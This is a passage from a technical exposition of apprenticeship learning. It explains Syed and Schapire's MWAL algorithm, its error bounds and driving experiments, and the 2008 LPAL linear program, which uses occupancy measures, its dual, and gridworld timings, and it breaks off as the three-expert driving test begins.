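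Each further round of balanced driving moves a little weight from safety to speed. Balanced driving remains the best response until the weight on safety falls below 3/8, the adversary's optimal choice, which takes 31 rounds. In round 32 the learner switches to fast driving, which leads on speed and ties on safety, so the weight moves back towards safety, but only a third as quickly. The learner then settles into a cycle of three fast rounds and one balanced round, and plays fast in 52 of the last 69 rounds.

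| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rounds before the first switch | 31 | 94 | |
| Share of balanced in the lottery | 48% | 32% | 25% |
| Lead on safety, per step | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Lead on speed, per step | 0.056 | 0.104 | 0.125 |

The guaranteed lead is the smaller of the two leads, so it is 0.056 per step after 100 rounds and 0.104 after 1,000, against a true value of 0.125. The shortfall comes almost entirely from the opening run of balanced driving, which stays in the lottery permanently. A lottery over only rounds 32 to 100 would have guaranteed 0.123. Out of T rounds, the opening run takes up roughly 3√T, so its share of the lottery shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and running ten times as many rounds cuts the shortfall by a factor of about three.

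The example also shows why MWAL returns the whole lottery rather than the policy from its last round. Each round produces a pure style, and no pure style guarantees more than zero.

### The guarantee and its error terms

Syed and Schapire's theorem concerns the mixed policy ψ that MWAL returns. With probability at least 1−δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(expert) + v∗ − ε

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of trajectories m satisfy

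T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²)

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1−γ))²

Here ε is the total error that the user will accept, and ε′ is a third of what remains after subtracting four kinds of fixed error:

ε′ = (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1−γ)) / 3

- **Planning, ε_P.** The policy in each round may earn up to ε_P less than the optimum for that round's reward.
- **Evaluation, ε_F.** Each computed feature expectation may be off by up to ε_F.
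- **Truncation, ε_H.** Real trajectories stop after some number of steps H, while feature expectations run for ever. The theorem asks for H ≥ ln(1/(ε_H(1−γ)))/(1−γ). When γ is 0.9, 47 steps keep this error below 0.1.
- **Representation, ε_R.** The true reward may differ from every allowed weighted sum of the features. For the weights that fit best, ε_R is the largest gap in any state.

Extra rounds and trajectories reduce only ε′, so they cannot help if the fixed errors already add up to ε. The fixed errors do not accumulate, however. If the planner falls short by ε_P in every round, the learner loses ε_P in total rather than Tε_P, because the lottery averages over the rounds.

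Without an expert, the user sets μ_E to zero, and the same number of rounds brings the learner's own value to within ε of the value of the resulting game. The guarantee then no longer depends on expert trajectories or the error from truncating them.

Syed and Schapire point out that at least one of the T policies must satisfy the guarantee on its own, since V(ψ) is the average of their values and at least one value must be as high as the average. Which policy qualifies depends on the reward. Fast driving qualifies if only speed is rewarded, and balanced driving qualifies if only safety is. Without knowing the reward, there is no way to tell which policy to keep. A user who wants a single policy with the full guarantee has to convert the lottery into one, and Syed, Bowling and Schapire showed how to do this in 2008.

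### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the same chain of inequalities that shows multiplicative weights can solve any zero-sum game. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives a compact version for a learner that plans and evaluates exactly. The learner's lead over the expert is L(w, ψ) = w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E. The weights and policy in round t are wₜ and πₜ, the average of the weights is w̄, and the final lottery over policies is ψ̄. The regret bound is Δ = √(2 ln k / T) + (ln k)/T.

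| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| v∗ = min over w, max over ψ, of L(w, ψ) | Von Neumann's theorem lets the adversary move first |
| ≤ max over ψ of L(w̄, ψ) | The average weights are one of the adversary's options, and perhaps not the best |
| ≤ (1/T) Σ max over ψ of L(wₜ, ψ) | A learner that may change policy every round does at least as well as one that may not |
| = (1/T) Σ L(wₜ, πₜ) | πₜ is optimal for the reward in round t |
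| ≤ min over w of (1/T) Σ L(w, πₜ) + 4Δ/(1−γ) | The adversary has low regret |
| = min over w of L(w, ψ̄) + 4Δ/(1−γ) | The lottery's feature expectations are the average over the rounds |
| ≤ V(ψ̄) − V(expert) + 4Δ/(1−γ) | The true weights cannot be worse for the learner than the worst weights |

The decisive step uses regret. The earlier steps only concern how the learner does against the weights the adversary chose, which could have been weak choices. Low regret means that no fixed choice of weights, including the true weights, would have made the learner do much worse.

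In the driving example with T = 100, the learner's average lead against the adversary's weights is about 0.137 per step, and the lottery guarantees a lead of 0.056. The difference, 0.081 per step, is the adversary's regret. The bound allows a regret of up to 0.499, which is more than the value of the game. For this problem, the proof guarantees a positive lead only once T reaches nearly 1,500, although the lottery already has one at T = 100.

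Syed's thesis carries the four errors through the same chain. MWAL has only an estimate of μ_E, so the proof replaces the true value with the estimate near the start and switches back near the end, adding ε′ + ε_H each time. Treating πₜ as optimal adds ε_P. The regret bound applies to the feature expectations that MWAL computed, not the true ones, so the proof adds ε_F when it switches to the computed ones and again when it switches back. The last step adds ε_R/(1−γ) for the learner's value and the same for the expert's. The third ε′ comes from the regret.

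The printed constant in the theorem is too small. Multiplicative weights runs on the rescaled leads, and undoing the rescaling multiplies Δ by 4/(1−γ). Syed's proof multiplies it by 1/(1−γ) and loses the 4. With the 4 restored, the same argument needs 16 times as many rounds:

T ≥ 72 ln k / (ε′(1−γ))²

The way T depends on k, γ and ε′ is unaffected, and so is every conclusion that Syed and Schapire draw from it.

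### Rounds and demonstrations compared with the projection algorithm

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of k, so extra features add few rounds. The table below gives the number of rounds when ε′ amounts to 0.1 per step (ε′(1−γ) = 0.1).

| Features | Rounds, as printed | Rounds, with the factor restored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 312 | 4,991 |
| 10 | 1,037 | 16,579 |
| 100 | 2,073 | 33,158 |
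| 1,000 | 3,109 | 49,736 |

Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the number of rounds. Precision is much more expensive: halving ε′ quadruples it.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm, the simpler of the two methods that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. That algorithm keeps a running point in the space of feature expectations. In each round it takes the arrow from this point to the expert as the reward weights, finds an optimal policy for them, and moves the point as close to the expert as it can along the line towards the new policy. A round costs the same as in MWAL. The proven number of rounds is of order

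k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(k/(ε(1−γ)))

which grows 200-fold between 10 and 1,000 features when ε(1−γ) is 0.1. Syed later found a variant, based on a theorem of David Blackwell's about games with vector payoffs, that removes the logarithm and needs a number of rounds proportional to k. That is still far more than ln k when there are many features.

These are upper bounds, and fewer rounds can be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng stopped after 30 rounds in all their driving experiments. The 2007 paper did not time the two algorithms against each other, so its claim that its algorithm is faster rests on the theorems.

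When there are few features and the tolerance ε is small, a modified version of the older projection algorithm needs fewer rounds than MWAL. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection algorithm is, with a slight change, an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a smooth function over a convex set. They then added steps that take probability away from policies that no longer help. The number of rounds for this version grows only like ln(1/ε), while methods of MWAL's type cannot improve on 1/ε². Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies MWAL's bound on rounds by a hundred, but adds only a fixed number of rounds to the modified projection algorithm. However, the modified algorithm converges to the point closest to the expert, so it quickly reaches a policy that imitates the expert.

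Accounts of MWAL do not always make that difference clear. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) correctly describes the algorithm as a game between a policy player that best-responds and a cost player that uses multiplicative weights, but gives its objective as the largest absolute difference between learner and expert on any feature. That holds only when the designer includes every feature together with its negative. When the signs of the reward weights are known, MWAL minimises the learner's largest shortfall and does not penalise surpluses.

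Syed and Schapire also counted it as an advantage that MWAL uses equal mixing probabilities, whereas the projection algorithm ends by solving a quadratic program to find them. This advantage turned out to be minor, since Zahavy and colleagues' version of the projection algorithm updates the mixing probabilities as it runs and does not need the final program.

MWAL's bound on demonstrations is smaller than Abbeel and Ng's because it lacks their factor of k. For the 64-feature grid, with γ at 0.99 and a tolerance of 10 points, it requires about 14,000 trajectories instead of 100,000, assuming perfect planning, evaluation, truncation and representation. Syed and Schapire conceded that this was not an improvement, because they believed, after a discussion with Abbeel, that their analysis would also apply to the projection algorithm.

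The two proofs require different numbers of trajectories because they measure the error in μ_E differently. Abbeel and Ng kept the Euclidean error of the whole vector below ε/2 by estimating each of its k entries to within ε/(2√k). Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of trajectories, so making the tolerance √k times smaller takes k times as many trajectories. The 2007 proof instead uses the fact that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in a policy's value is at most the largest error in any single entry. Each entry can then be estimated to within a tolerance that does not depend on k. The number of trajectories depends on k only through the chance that one of the k estimates falls outside that tolerance, which adds a factor logarithmic in k.

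### When the features do not capture the reward

The term 2ε_R/(1−γ) accounts for imperfections in the designer's list of features. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of the features by at most 0.01 in every state, the guarantee weakens by 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and by 2 when γ is 0.99. The loss per step is 0.02 in both cases. In the driving example, the guaranteed lead is 0.125 per step, so a reward error of 0.0625 is enough to cancel it.

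The term is useful only when the gap is small. For example, when the true weights are 0.25 on safety and −0.75 on speed, so that speed has the wrong sign, the closest reward the game allows differs from the true one by 0.9 for balanced driving. The theorem then allows the learner to do as much as 1.675 per step worse than the expert, but the exact maximin policy does only 0.0625 worse. MWAL does not break down when the signs are wrong, but the theorem's bound is too loose to be informative.

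A designer can reduce ε_R by adding features that the list would otherwise leave out, and the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. But each new feature also gives the adversary another place to put its weight, so the game value, and with it the guaranteed lead, can fall or stay the same but never rise.

### When the transitions are unknown

MWAL needs the transition function, both to plan and to evaluate policies. Syed and Schapire sketched a way to estimate it from the demonstrations, based on Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's work on exploration in reinforcement learning. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from what happened after each of the expert's actions, so the demonstrations must record actions as well as states. It trusts these estimates only for the set Z of state-action pairs that the expert visited often. In the learner's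 model, every state-action pair outside Z leads to a "dead state". MWAL then runs on this pessimistic model, in which leaving Z never appears worthwhile.

The expert itself rarely leaves Z, so the model understates the expert's performance only slightly. Syed and Schapire state that the substitution adds an error of order ε if the number of trajectories is at least of order

(|S|³|A|/(8ε³)) · ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| · ln(2|S||A|/δ)

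Unlike the original bound, this one grows with the number of states. For a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, |S|³|A| is about 18 trillion.

The driving example shows another drawback. The expert there always drives erratically, so Z contains only erratic driving. The learner has no data on the other three styles and cannot find out what they would do without trying them. Its model sends all three to the dead state, so it ends up copying the expert. Any remaining lead over the expert is the value of the game inside Z, which can be far below v∗.

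### The driving test of 2007

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a simulated three-lane highway much like Abbeel and Ng's, with randomly generated traffic. The reward depended on three features:

- collision, worth 0 when the car touches another car and ½ otherwise;
- off-road, worth 0 when the car is on the grass and ½ otherwise;
- speed, worth ½, ¾ or 1 for the slow, medium and fast settings.

All three have the sign the game requires. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove badly on purpose, going at the lowest speed, trying to hit cars and leaving the road. MWAL and the projection algorithm each learned from both experts, and MWAL also ran without an expert.

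| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts to the last digit shown, including the crashes. The bad expert is the best case for MWAL, which effectively ignored the demonstration. Syed calls the expert's driving essentially the worst possible under any allowed weights, so a policy that is better on all three features is easy to find, and the game value is positive.

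From the fast expert, MWAL learned to drive in a way that nobody would want, with one collision every two seconds. It could have avoided every collision by slowing to medium, the fastest speed at which the car can always avoid hitting anything. But the adversary may put all the weight on speed, and under that reward any policy that ever slows down does worse than an expert that never does. To match the expert under every allowed reward, as the guarantee requires, the learner must therefore stay at top speed and can only limit the number of collisions. The policy from Syed's second hand-written reward, which also drove fast and stayed on the road, had the same rate of 0.5 collisions per second, so this may be close to the lowest rate possible at top speed.

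A human observer would give up a little speed to avoid many crashes. A designer who knows that collisions matter more than speed has to encode that in the features or in tighter limits on the weights.

The theorem does not account for MWAL's improvement here. No policy can beat this expert on speed, so the game value is zero, and driving just like the expert would have satisfied the guarantee. MWAL halved the collisions because its update never reduces a weight to zero. Collisions carry some weight in every round, so among equally fast policies, the planner picks the one with the fewest collisions.

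The run without an expert has a similar gap between the objective and the result. Driving at medium speed without crashing attains the highest possible guarantee, ½ per step, and Syed and Schapire describe it as the best policy for the worst-case reward. Driving at the lowest speed without crashing would guarantee just as much, because the speed feature is never below ½. MWAL produced medium speed because speed also keeps a positive weight in every round.

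## The 2008 linear program that returns a stationary policy

MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm both return a mixed policy, which Syed considers unnatural. An agent with a mixed policy draws one policy at random at the start, so two agents with the same mixed policy may behave quite differently. One may do worse than the expert, because the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. If the policies in the mix have little in common, it is hard to describe what the agent will do. There can also be thousands of them, one for each round of MWAL. A stationary policy is a single table of action probabilities with one row per state, which is much easier to store and read.

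*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn any such lottery into a stationary policy with the same value. It also shows that a single linear program can produce a stationary maximin policy without a lottery or repeated rounds. Both results depend on describing a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

### Describing a policy by its visits

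The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The counts for all pairs add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The occupancy measure contains everything needed to compute the policy's feature expectations and value:

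μᵢ(π) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a)

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) x(s, a)

Here the features and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, as they do in the four-style driving example. Both formulas are linear in the visit counts but not in the action probabilities, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. The linear program therefore optimizes over visit counts rather than the policy itself.

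Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since an agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there. Let α(s) be the probability of starting in state s. Every other arrival in s follows a visit to some state s′ one step earlier, and it counts γ times as much as that visit. Therefore

Σ over a of x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ over s′, a′ of x(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s)

for every state s. These equations, together with x(s, a) ≥ 0, are the flow constraints. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, there are 16,384 such equations in 65,536 unknowns.

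### Each solution belongs to one stationary policy

The visit counts of any policy satisfy the flow constraints. Syed and colleagues also needed the converse, that any numbers satisfying the constraints are the visit counts of some stationary policy. To find that policy, divide each count by the total for its state:

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ over a′ of x(s, a′)

Textbooks already contained an equivalent result, but their proof is short and direct. It begins with a fixed stationary policy π. That policy takes action a on a fraction π(s, a) of its visits to s, so its occupancy measure satisfies

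x(s, a) = π(s, a) · [α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s)]

This system has only one solution. If there were two, their difference d would satisfy the same equation without the starting term:

d(s, a) = π(s, a) · γ Σ d(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s)

Now add up the absolute values of both sides over all state-action pairs. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and so do the transition probabilities from each pair, the right-hand side comes to at most γ Σ |d|. Hence Σ |d| ≤ γ Σ |d|, and since γ is less than 1, d must be zero everywhere. (Syed and colleagues express the same argument as a property of a matrix.)

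Any x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy π defined by the division above. The flow constraint for s makes the total for that state equal to the expression in square brackets, so x(s, a) is π(s, a) times that expression. This is the system for π, whose only solution is π's occupancy measure. No other stationary policy can have the same visit counts, because the system determines π(s, a) in every state that the agent visits.

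In a state that the agent never visits, the division is zero by zero. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that the policy can choose any action there, since the choice does not affect the visit counts. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by assuming that the agent may start in any state.

### Turning a lottery into a stationary policy

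Suppose a lottery picks policy πⱼ with probability λⱼ, and πⱼ has occupancy measure xⱼ. The lottery's expected visit counts are the weighted average Σ λⱼxⱼ. Each xⱼ satisfies the flow constraints, and the average does too because the constraints are linear. Dividing each averaged state-action count by the total for its state therefore gives a stationary policy with the same visit counts as the lottery. This policy also has the same feature expectations and value under every reward, so the conversion doesn't require knowing the true reward.

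For example, suppose a car on a two-lane road starts in the left lane (state 1). Policy 1 stays there forever. Policy 2 immediately moves to the right lane (state 2) and stays there. The discount factor is 0.9, and the lottery selects each policy with probability 1/2.

| Expected discounted visits | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| State 1, move | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
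| State 2, stay | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Under the lottery, the agent makes 5.5 expected visits to state 1 and stays on 5 of them. The stationary policy should therefore stay in state 1 with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11.

The stationary policy should stay in state 1 with probability 10/11, because the two policies' actions there must be weighted by how often each policy visits the state, and policy 1 makes ten visits for every one that policy 2 makes. A car that stays with probability p makes 1/(1 − 0.9p) expected discounted visits to state 1. When p is 10/11, this gives 5.5 visits, which is the correct number. Weighting the two policies equally would make p 1/2 and give only 1.8 visits.

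The two policies produce the same average visits but different individual trips. With the lottery, half the cars never change lanes and half change immediately. With the stationary policy, every car eventually changes lanes, after 11 steps on average, and never changes back. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that even a policy that depends on its whole history has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, but they stress that the distribution of trajectories differs. They also point out that the counterpart depends on the discount factor. In the two-lane example, the stationary policy's probability of staying is 1/(2−γ), which rises from 10/11 to 100/101 as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

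A stationary policy can make the outcome more predictable than a lottery over policies. In the four-style driving example, the maximin lottery draws one style at the start, balanced with probability 1/4 or fast with probability 3/4, while the stationary policy draws again at every step with the same odds. If only speed matters, both finish 1.25 ahead of the expert on average. The lottery finishes either 2 ahead or 1 behind, a standard deviation of 1.3, while the stationary policy has a standard deviation of only 0.3. The stationary policy finishes behind the expert only if it draws balanced at nearly every one of the first dozen steps. Changing style constantly carries no penalty in this example, though it might in a real car.

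### MWAL-Dual

To convert MWAL's lottery, one needs the occupancy measure of each policy in it. An old method of planning supplies them. If the reward is known, a linear program that maximises

Σ R(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to the flow constraints returns the visit counts of an optimal policy. Textbooks call this the dual method, because the more common linear program for planning has the value of each state as its unknowns.

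Syed and colleagues put this planner into MWAL and named the result MWAL-Dual. In each round, the linear program returns an optimal policy's visit counts for the adversary's current weights, and the learner computes its feature expectations from the counts by addition. After T rounds, the algorithm averages the T tables of visit counts and divides each entry by its state's total to get a stationary policy. This policy has the same value as MWAL's lottery under any reward, so MWAL's guarantee carries over. After 100 rounds of the driving example, the policy would choose balanced driving with probability 0.48 at each step and fast driving otherwise.

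The same conversion works for the projection algorithm's lottery, as long as someone computes the visit counts of the policies in it.

### LPAL

MWAL-Dual solves a linear program in every round, but a single one is enough to solve the whole game. The learner's choice of policy is now a choice of numbers x under linear constraints. Since the worst case is always a single feature, the program needs only one constraint per feature to account for every possible set of weights. LPAL, short for Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning, therefore solves this program:

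maximise B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E(i) for each feature i
- Σ over a of x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s) for each state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state s and action a

Here μ_E(i) is the expert's expectation for feature i. The first set of constraints keeps B at or below the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature, so maximising B maximises that lead. LPAL then divides each visit count by the total for its state to get a policy. The program closely resembles the one that McMahan and colleagues had used for a robot avoiding hidden sensors, but it uses leads over an expert instead of costs.

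*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) attributes the method's simplicity to the limits on the reward weights. If the weights could be any vector of Euclidean length at most 1, the worst case could be any of infinitely many combinations of features, which a finite list of linear constraints would not cover.

The driving example has one state, so there are four visit counts, one for each style. The flow constraint requires them to add up to 10. The constraints on B are

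B ≤ 0.9x(careful) + 0.6x(balanced) + 0.1x(fast) + 0.1x(erratic) − 1

B ≤ 0.1x(careful) + 0.6x(balanced) + 0.9x(fast) + 0.7x(erratic) − 7

The best solution is x(balanced) = 2.5 and x(fast) = 7.5, which makes both right-hand sides equal to 1.25. Dividing by 10 gives probabilities of 1/4 for balanced and 3/4 for fast. MWAL was still short of the guaranteed lead of 1.25 after 1,000 rounds.

LPAL's policy can also be easier to read than a converted MWAL lottery, which may randomise wherever the policies in the lottery disagree. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution in which at most |S| + k of the unknowns are non-zero. One of these is reserved for B, and each visited state needs at least one action, so at most k − 1 states can have more than one. With 64 features, there is therefore a maximin policy that randomises in no more than 63 states, however many states there are.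 (Some solvers return a different optimal solution, which may randomise more often.)

A designer can add other limits, as long as they are linear in the visit counts. For example, if fast driving may account for at most half of the discounted steps, so x(fast) ≤ 5, the largest guaranteed lead falls from 1.25 to 0.83. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the same flow constraints and the same division to transfer an expert's behaviour to a new environment. Its program finds the visit counts closest to the expert's that keep a separate cost within a budget.

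### Why LPAL has the same guarantee

With an exact solver and exact values of μ_E, LPAL's policy satisfies

V(LPAL) ≥ V(expert) + v∗

The proof first shows that the program's maximum B is at least v∗. Some mixed policy guarantees a lead of v∗, and its stationary counterpart matches its lead on each feature, so the counterpart's visit counts and B = v∗ together satisfy all the constraints. The proof then shows that LPAL's policy leads the expert by at least B under the true reward. The policy leads by at least B on every feature, and its lead under the true reward is a weighted average of those leads because the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

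If each estimate of μ_E(i) is off by at most ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε. The errors can lower the optimal B by up to ε, and the true lead on a feature can be up to ε smaller than the estimated lead.

The program gives a second proof that v∗ is never negative. The expert's own visit counts satisfy the flow constraints and make every lead zero, so B = 0 is always feasible. Unlike the 2007 proof, this one does not use von Neumann's theorem.

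LPAL's computation is bounded by the running time of a linear-programming solver instead of MWAL's number of rounds. Syed gives the bound for a typical solver as of order n^3.5 · log n · log(1/ε), where n is |S||A| + k and ε is the solver's error. The running time grows quickly with n, but extra accuracy takes much less computation than in MWAL, because each further digit of accuracy adds only a fixed amount of work.

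### The dual program finds a reward for the expert

In the driving example, the weights (3/8, 5/8) proved that no policy could guarantee a lead above 1.25. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that searches for the tightest bound of this kind. We can derive LPAL's dual in two steps.

First, choose any allowed reward weights w. Multiply the constraint on B for each feature by that feature's weight, and add the results. Because the weights sum to 1,

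B ≤ Σ w·φ(s, a) x(s, a) − w·μ_E

Second, choose a number u(s) for each state so that, for every action a,

u(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of θ(s, a, s′) u(s′)

Then w·φ(s, a) is at most u(s) − γ Σ θ(s, a, s′) u(s′), and putting this larger quantity into the previous inequality keeps it true. By the flow constraints, the terms in u then add up to Σ α(s) u(s), which leaves

B ≤ Σ α(s) u(s) − w·μ_E

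The right-hand side does not contain the visit counts, so it is an upper bound on the guaranteed lead of every policy. The dual program minimizes this bound over w and u. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the minimum equals the largest B.

The condition on u means that an agent can earn no more than u(s) from state s under the reward w·φ. The smallest numbers that satisfy it are the optimal values of the states, and with them Σ α(s) u(s) is the value of an optimal policy for w. The dual program therefore finds the reward weights under which the expert comes closest to optimal, and its value is the expert's shortfall under those weights, which matches Section 2's formula for v∗.

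Because the driving example has only one state, u is ten times the highest per-step reward of any style. The expert's value is the weight on safety plus 7 times the weight on speed.

| Weights (safety, speed) | Best style | Optimal value | Expert's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Fast | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| (1/4, 3/4) | Fast | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| (3/8, 5/8) | Balanced or fast | 6 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
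| (1/2, 1/2) | Balanced | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | Careful | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The gap is smallest at (3/8, 5/8), where it equals the game value of 1.25.

The dual program is thus a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and many solvers return its solution along with the policy. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, showed that if the expert is optimal for the true reward, the dual solutions are exactly the weights for which the expert is optimal, so they include the true weights. Even if the expert is not optimal, every maximin policy is optimal for the dual weights.

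The dual weights alone are not enough to recover a maximin policy. Under the weights (3/8, 5/8), balanced driving, fast driving and every mixture of the two are equally good. A planner given only this reward could choose fast driving all the time, which does not guarantee any lead. The mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 comes from the original program.

The dual weights are also not a reliable estimate of what the expert wants. For the erratic driver, they are the weights that make erratic driving look least bad. Even an optimal expert may be optimal for many rewards. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) points out that the dual program then selects one arbitrarily. If the designer includes both a feature and its negative, equal weights on the two produce a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so it fits any expert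 perfectly but is useless as an estimate. Junca and Leiva add a penalty for moving away from a prior guess at the reward, which favours plausible weights when the guess is reasonable.

The dual also shows how LPAL differs from the older algorithms. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe classic inverse reinforcement learning as solving such a dual by repeatedly fixing a reward, solving the planning problem and adjusting the reward. MWAL follows the same pattern. LPAL has no inner planning problem, because its solver finds the policy and the weights together.

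### The gridworld timings of 2008

Syed and colleagues compared the algorithms' running times on grids of different sizes. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30% chance of sending it to a random cell. They divided each grid into equal square regions and used one feature per region, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. The true reward put weight on a few random regions, and the expert was optimal for that reward. Every algorithm received the expert's exact feature expectations.

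The experiments used MWAL with two standard planners, value iteration and policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The table gives the average number of seconds, over 10 trials, that an ordinary desktop computer of the time took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's. All these grids had 64 features.

| Grid | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
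|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 24 × 24 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 32 × 32 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 247 | 2.8 |
| 48 × 48 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 114 | 85.3 | 3,652 | 30.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was the fastest on every grid. Its running time rose about 400-fold from the smallest grid to the largest, which had 256 times as many states. The worst-case bound for a typical solver would have allowed an increase of more than 200 million-fold.

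The abstract of the 2008 paper advertises a speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude. With 64 features, LPAL was only 2.5 to 7 times faster than MWAL with policy iteration. The much larger gains came with more features, as the times for the 48 by 48 grid show:

| Features | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 144 | 136 | 80 | 800 | 11.4 |
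| 256 | 244 | 150 | 816 | 16.9 |
| 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16.3 |
| 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11.1 |

With 2,304 features, one for each cell, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL with policy iteration took 1,402, about 126 times as long. MWAL's times grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, although its bound on rounds grows only with the logarithm of that number, probably because it evaluated every policy separately for each feature. MWAL-Dual computes all the feature expectations from one table of visit counts, and its time rose by less than half. The other two versions of MWAL could have used the same shortcut, since solving a single system of linear equations gives the visit counts of a fixed policy. So part of LPAL's advantage with many features probably comes from how Syed and colleagues implemented MWAL.

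LPAL's time fell at the highest feature counts. They suggest that this is because extra constraints often make a linear program easier to solve.

MWAL-Dual was the slowest algorithm on every grid with 64 features and took more than eight hours on the largest. Syed and colleagues suspect this was due to the overhead of calling a general-purpose solver in every round, whereas LPAL calls it once. They suggest giving MWAL-Dual closer control over the solver. Only the objective changes between rounds, so the previous solution still satisfies every constraint and could serve as a starting point. With 2,304 features, MWAL-Dual was faster than the other two versions of MWAL because the time it saved on evaluation outweighed the overhead.

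The 95% target may have favoured MWAL. A real user could not stop MWAL as soon as the policy reached the target, because checking this requires the true reward, which the user does not have.

These tests measured speed. They could not show whether a learner improves on the expert, because every cell belongs to exactly one region, so a policy that spends more time than the expert in one region must spend less in another. The game value is therefore zero, and an exact maximin policy matches the expert on every region. In a driving test in the same paper, where the experts were usually far from optimal, LPAL's policies earned less reward than MWAL's.

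### The need for explicit transition probabilities

The transition probabilities are coefficients in LPAL's flow constraints, so the solver needs all of them before it can start. MWAL uses them only indirectly, through one procedure that plans for a given reward and another that estimates a policy's feature expectations. Its guarantee allows for errors in both procedures. With MWAL, an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities could therefore learn a policy for each reward by trial and error, then run the policy to estimate its feature expectations.

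The published version of MWAL-Dual has the same requirement as LPAL because it plans by linear programming. Syed notes that other methods also produce visit counts. Tao Wang and colleagues had developed versions of value iteration and Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, that work directly with visit counts. Their version of Q-learning does not need the transition probabilities.

Even when the probabilities are known, LPAL needs one variable for every state-action pair. The 256 by 256 grid has 262,144 such pairs, which a desktop computer could handle in 2008. But a driving task whose state records the positions of five cars, with 100 possible positions each, has ten billion states. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large state spaces call for sampling or function approximation, and later linear programs for apprenticeship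 learning use both.

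## Why equal guarantees gave unequal policies, 2008 to 2010

When Syed and colleagues tried MWAL and LPAL with suboptimal experts, LPAL's policies earned clearly less reward than MWAL's, even though the two algorithms pursue the same objective and have the same guarantee. In his 2010 thesis, Syed suggested an explanation based on an older idea in game theory about how to choose among several optimal strategies.

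### The driving test with three experts

The test used a three-lane highway simulator with the same features as in 2007: avoiding collisions, staying on the road, and speed. Each of the three experts was optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total is 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other features. Syed and colleagues scored every policy under 10,000 random reward weights and averaged the scores.

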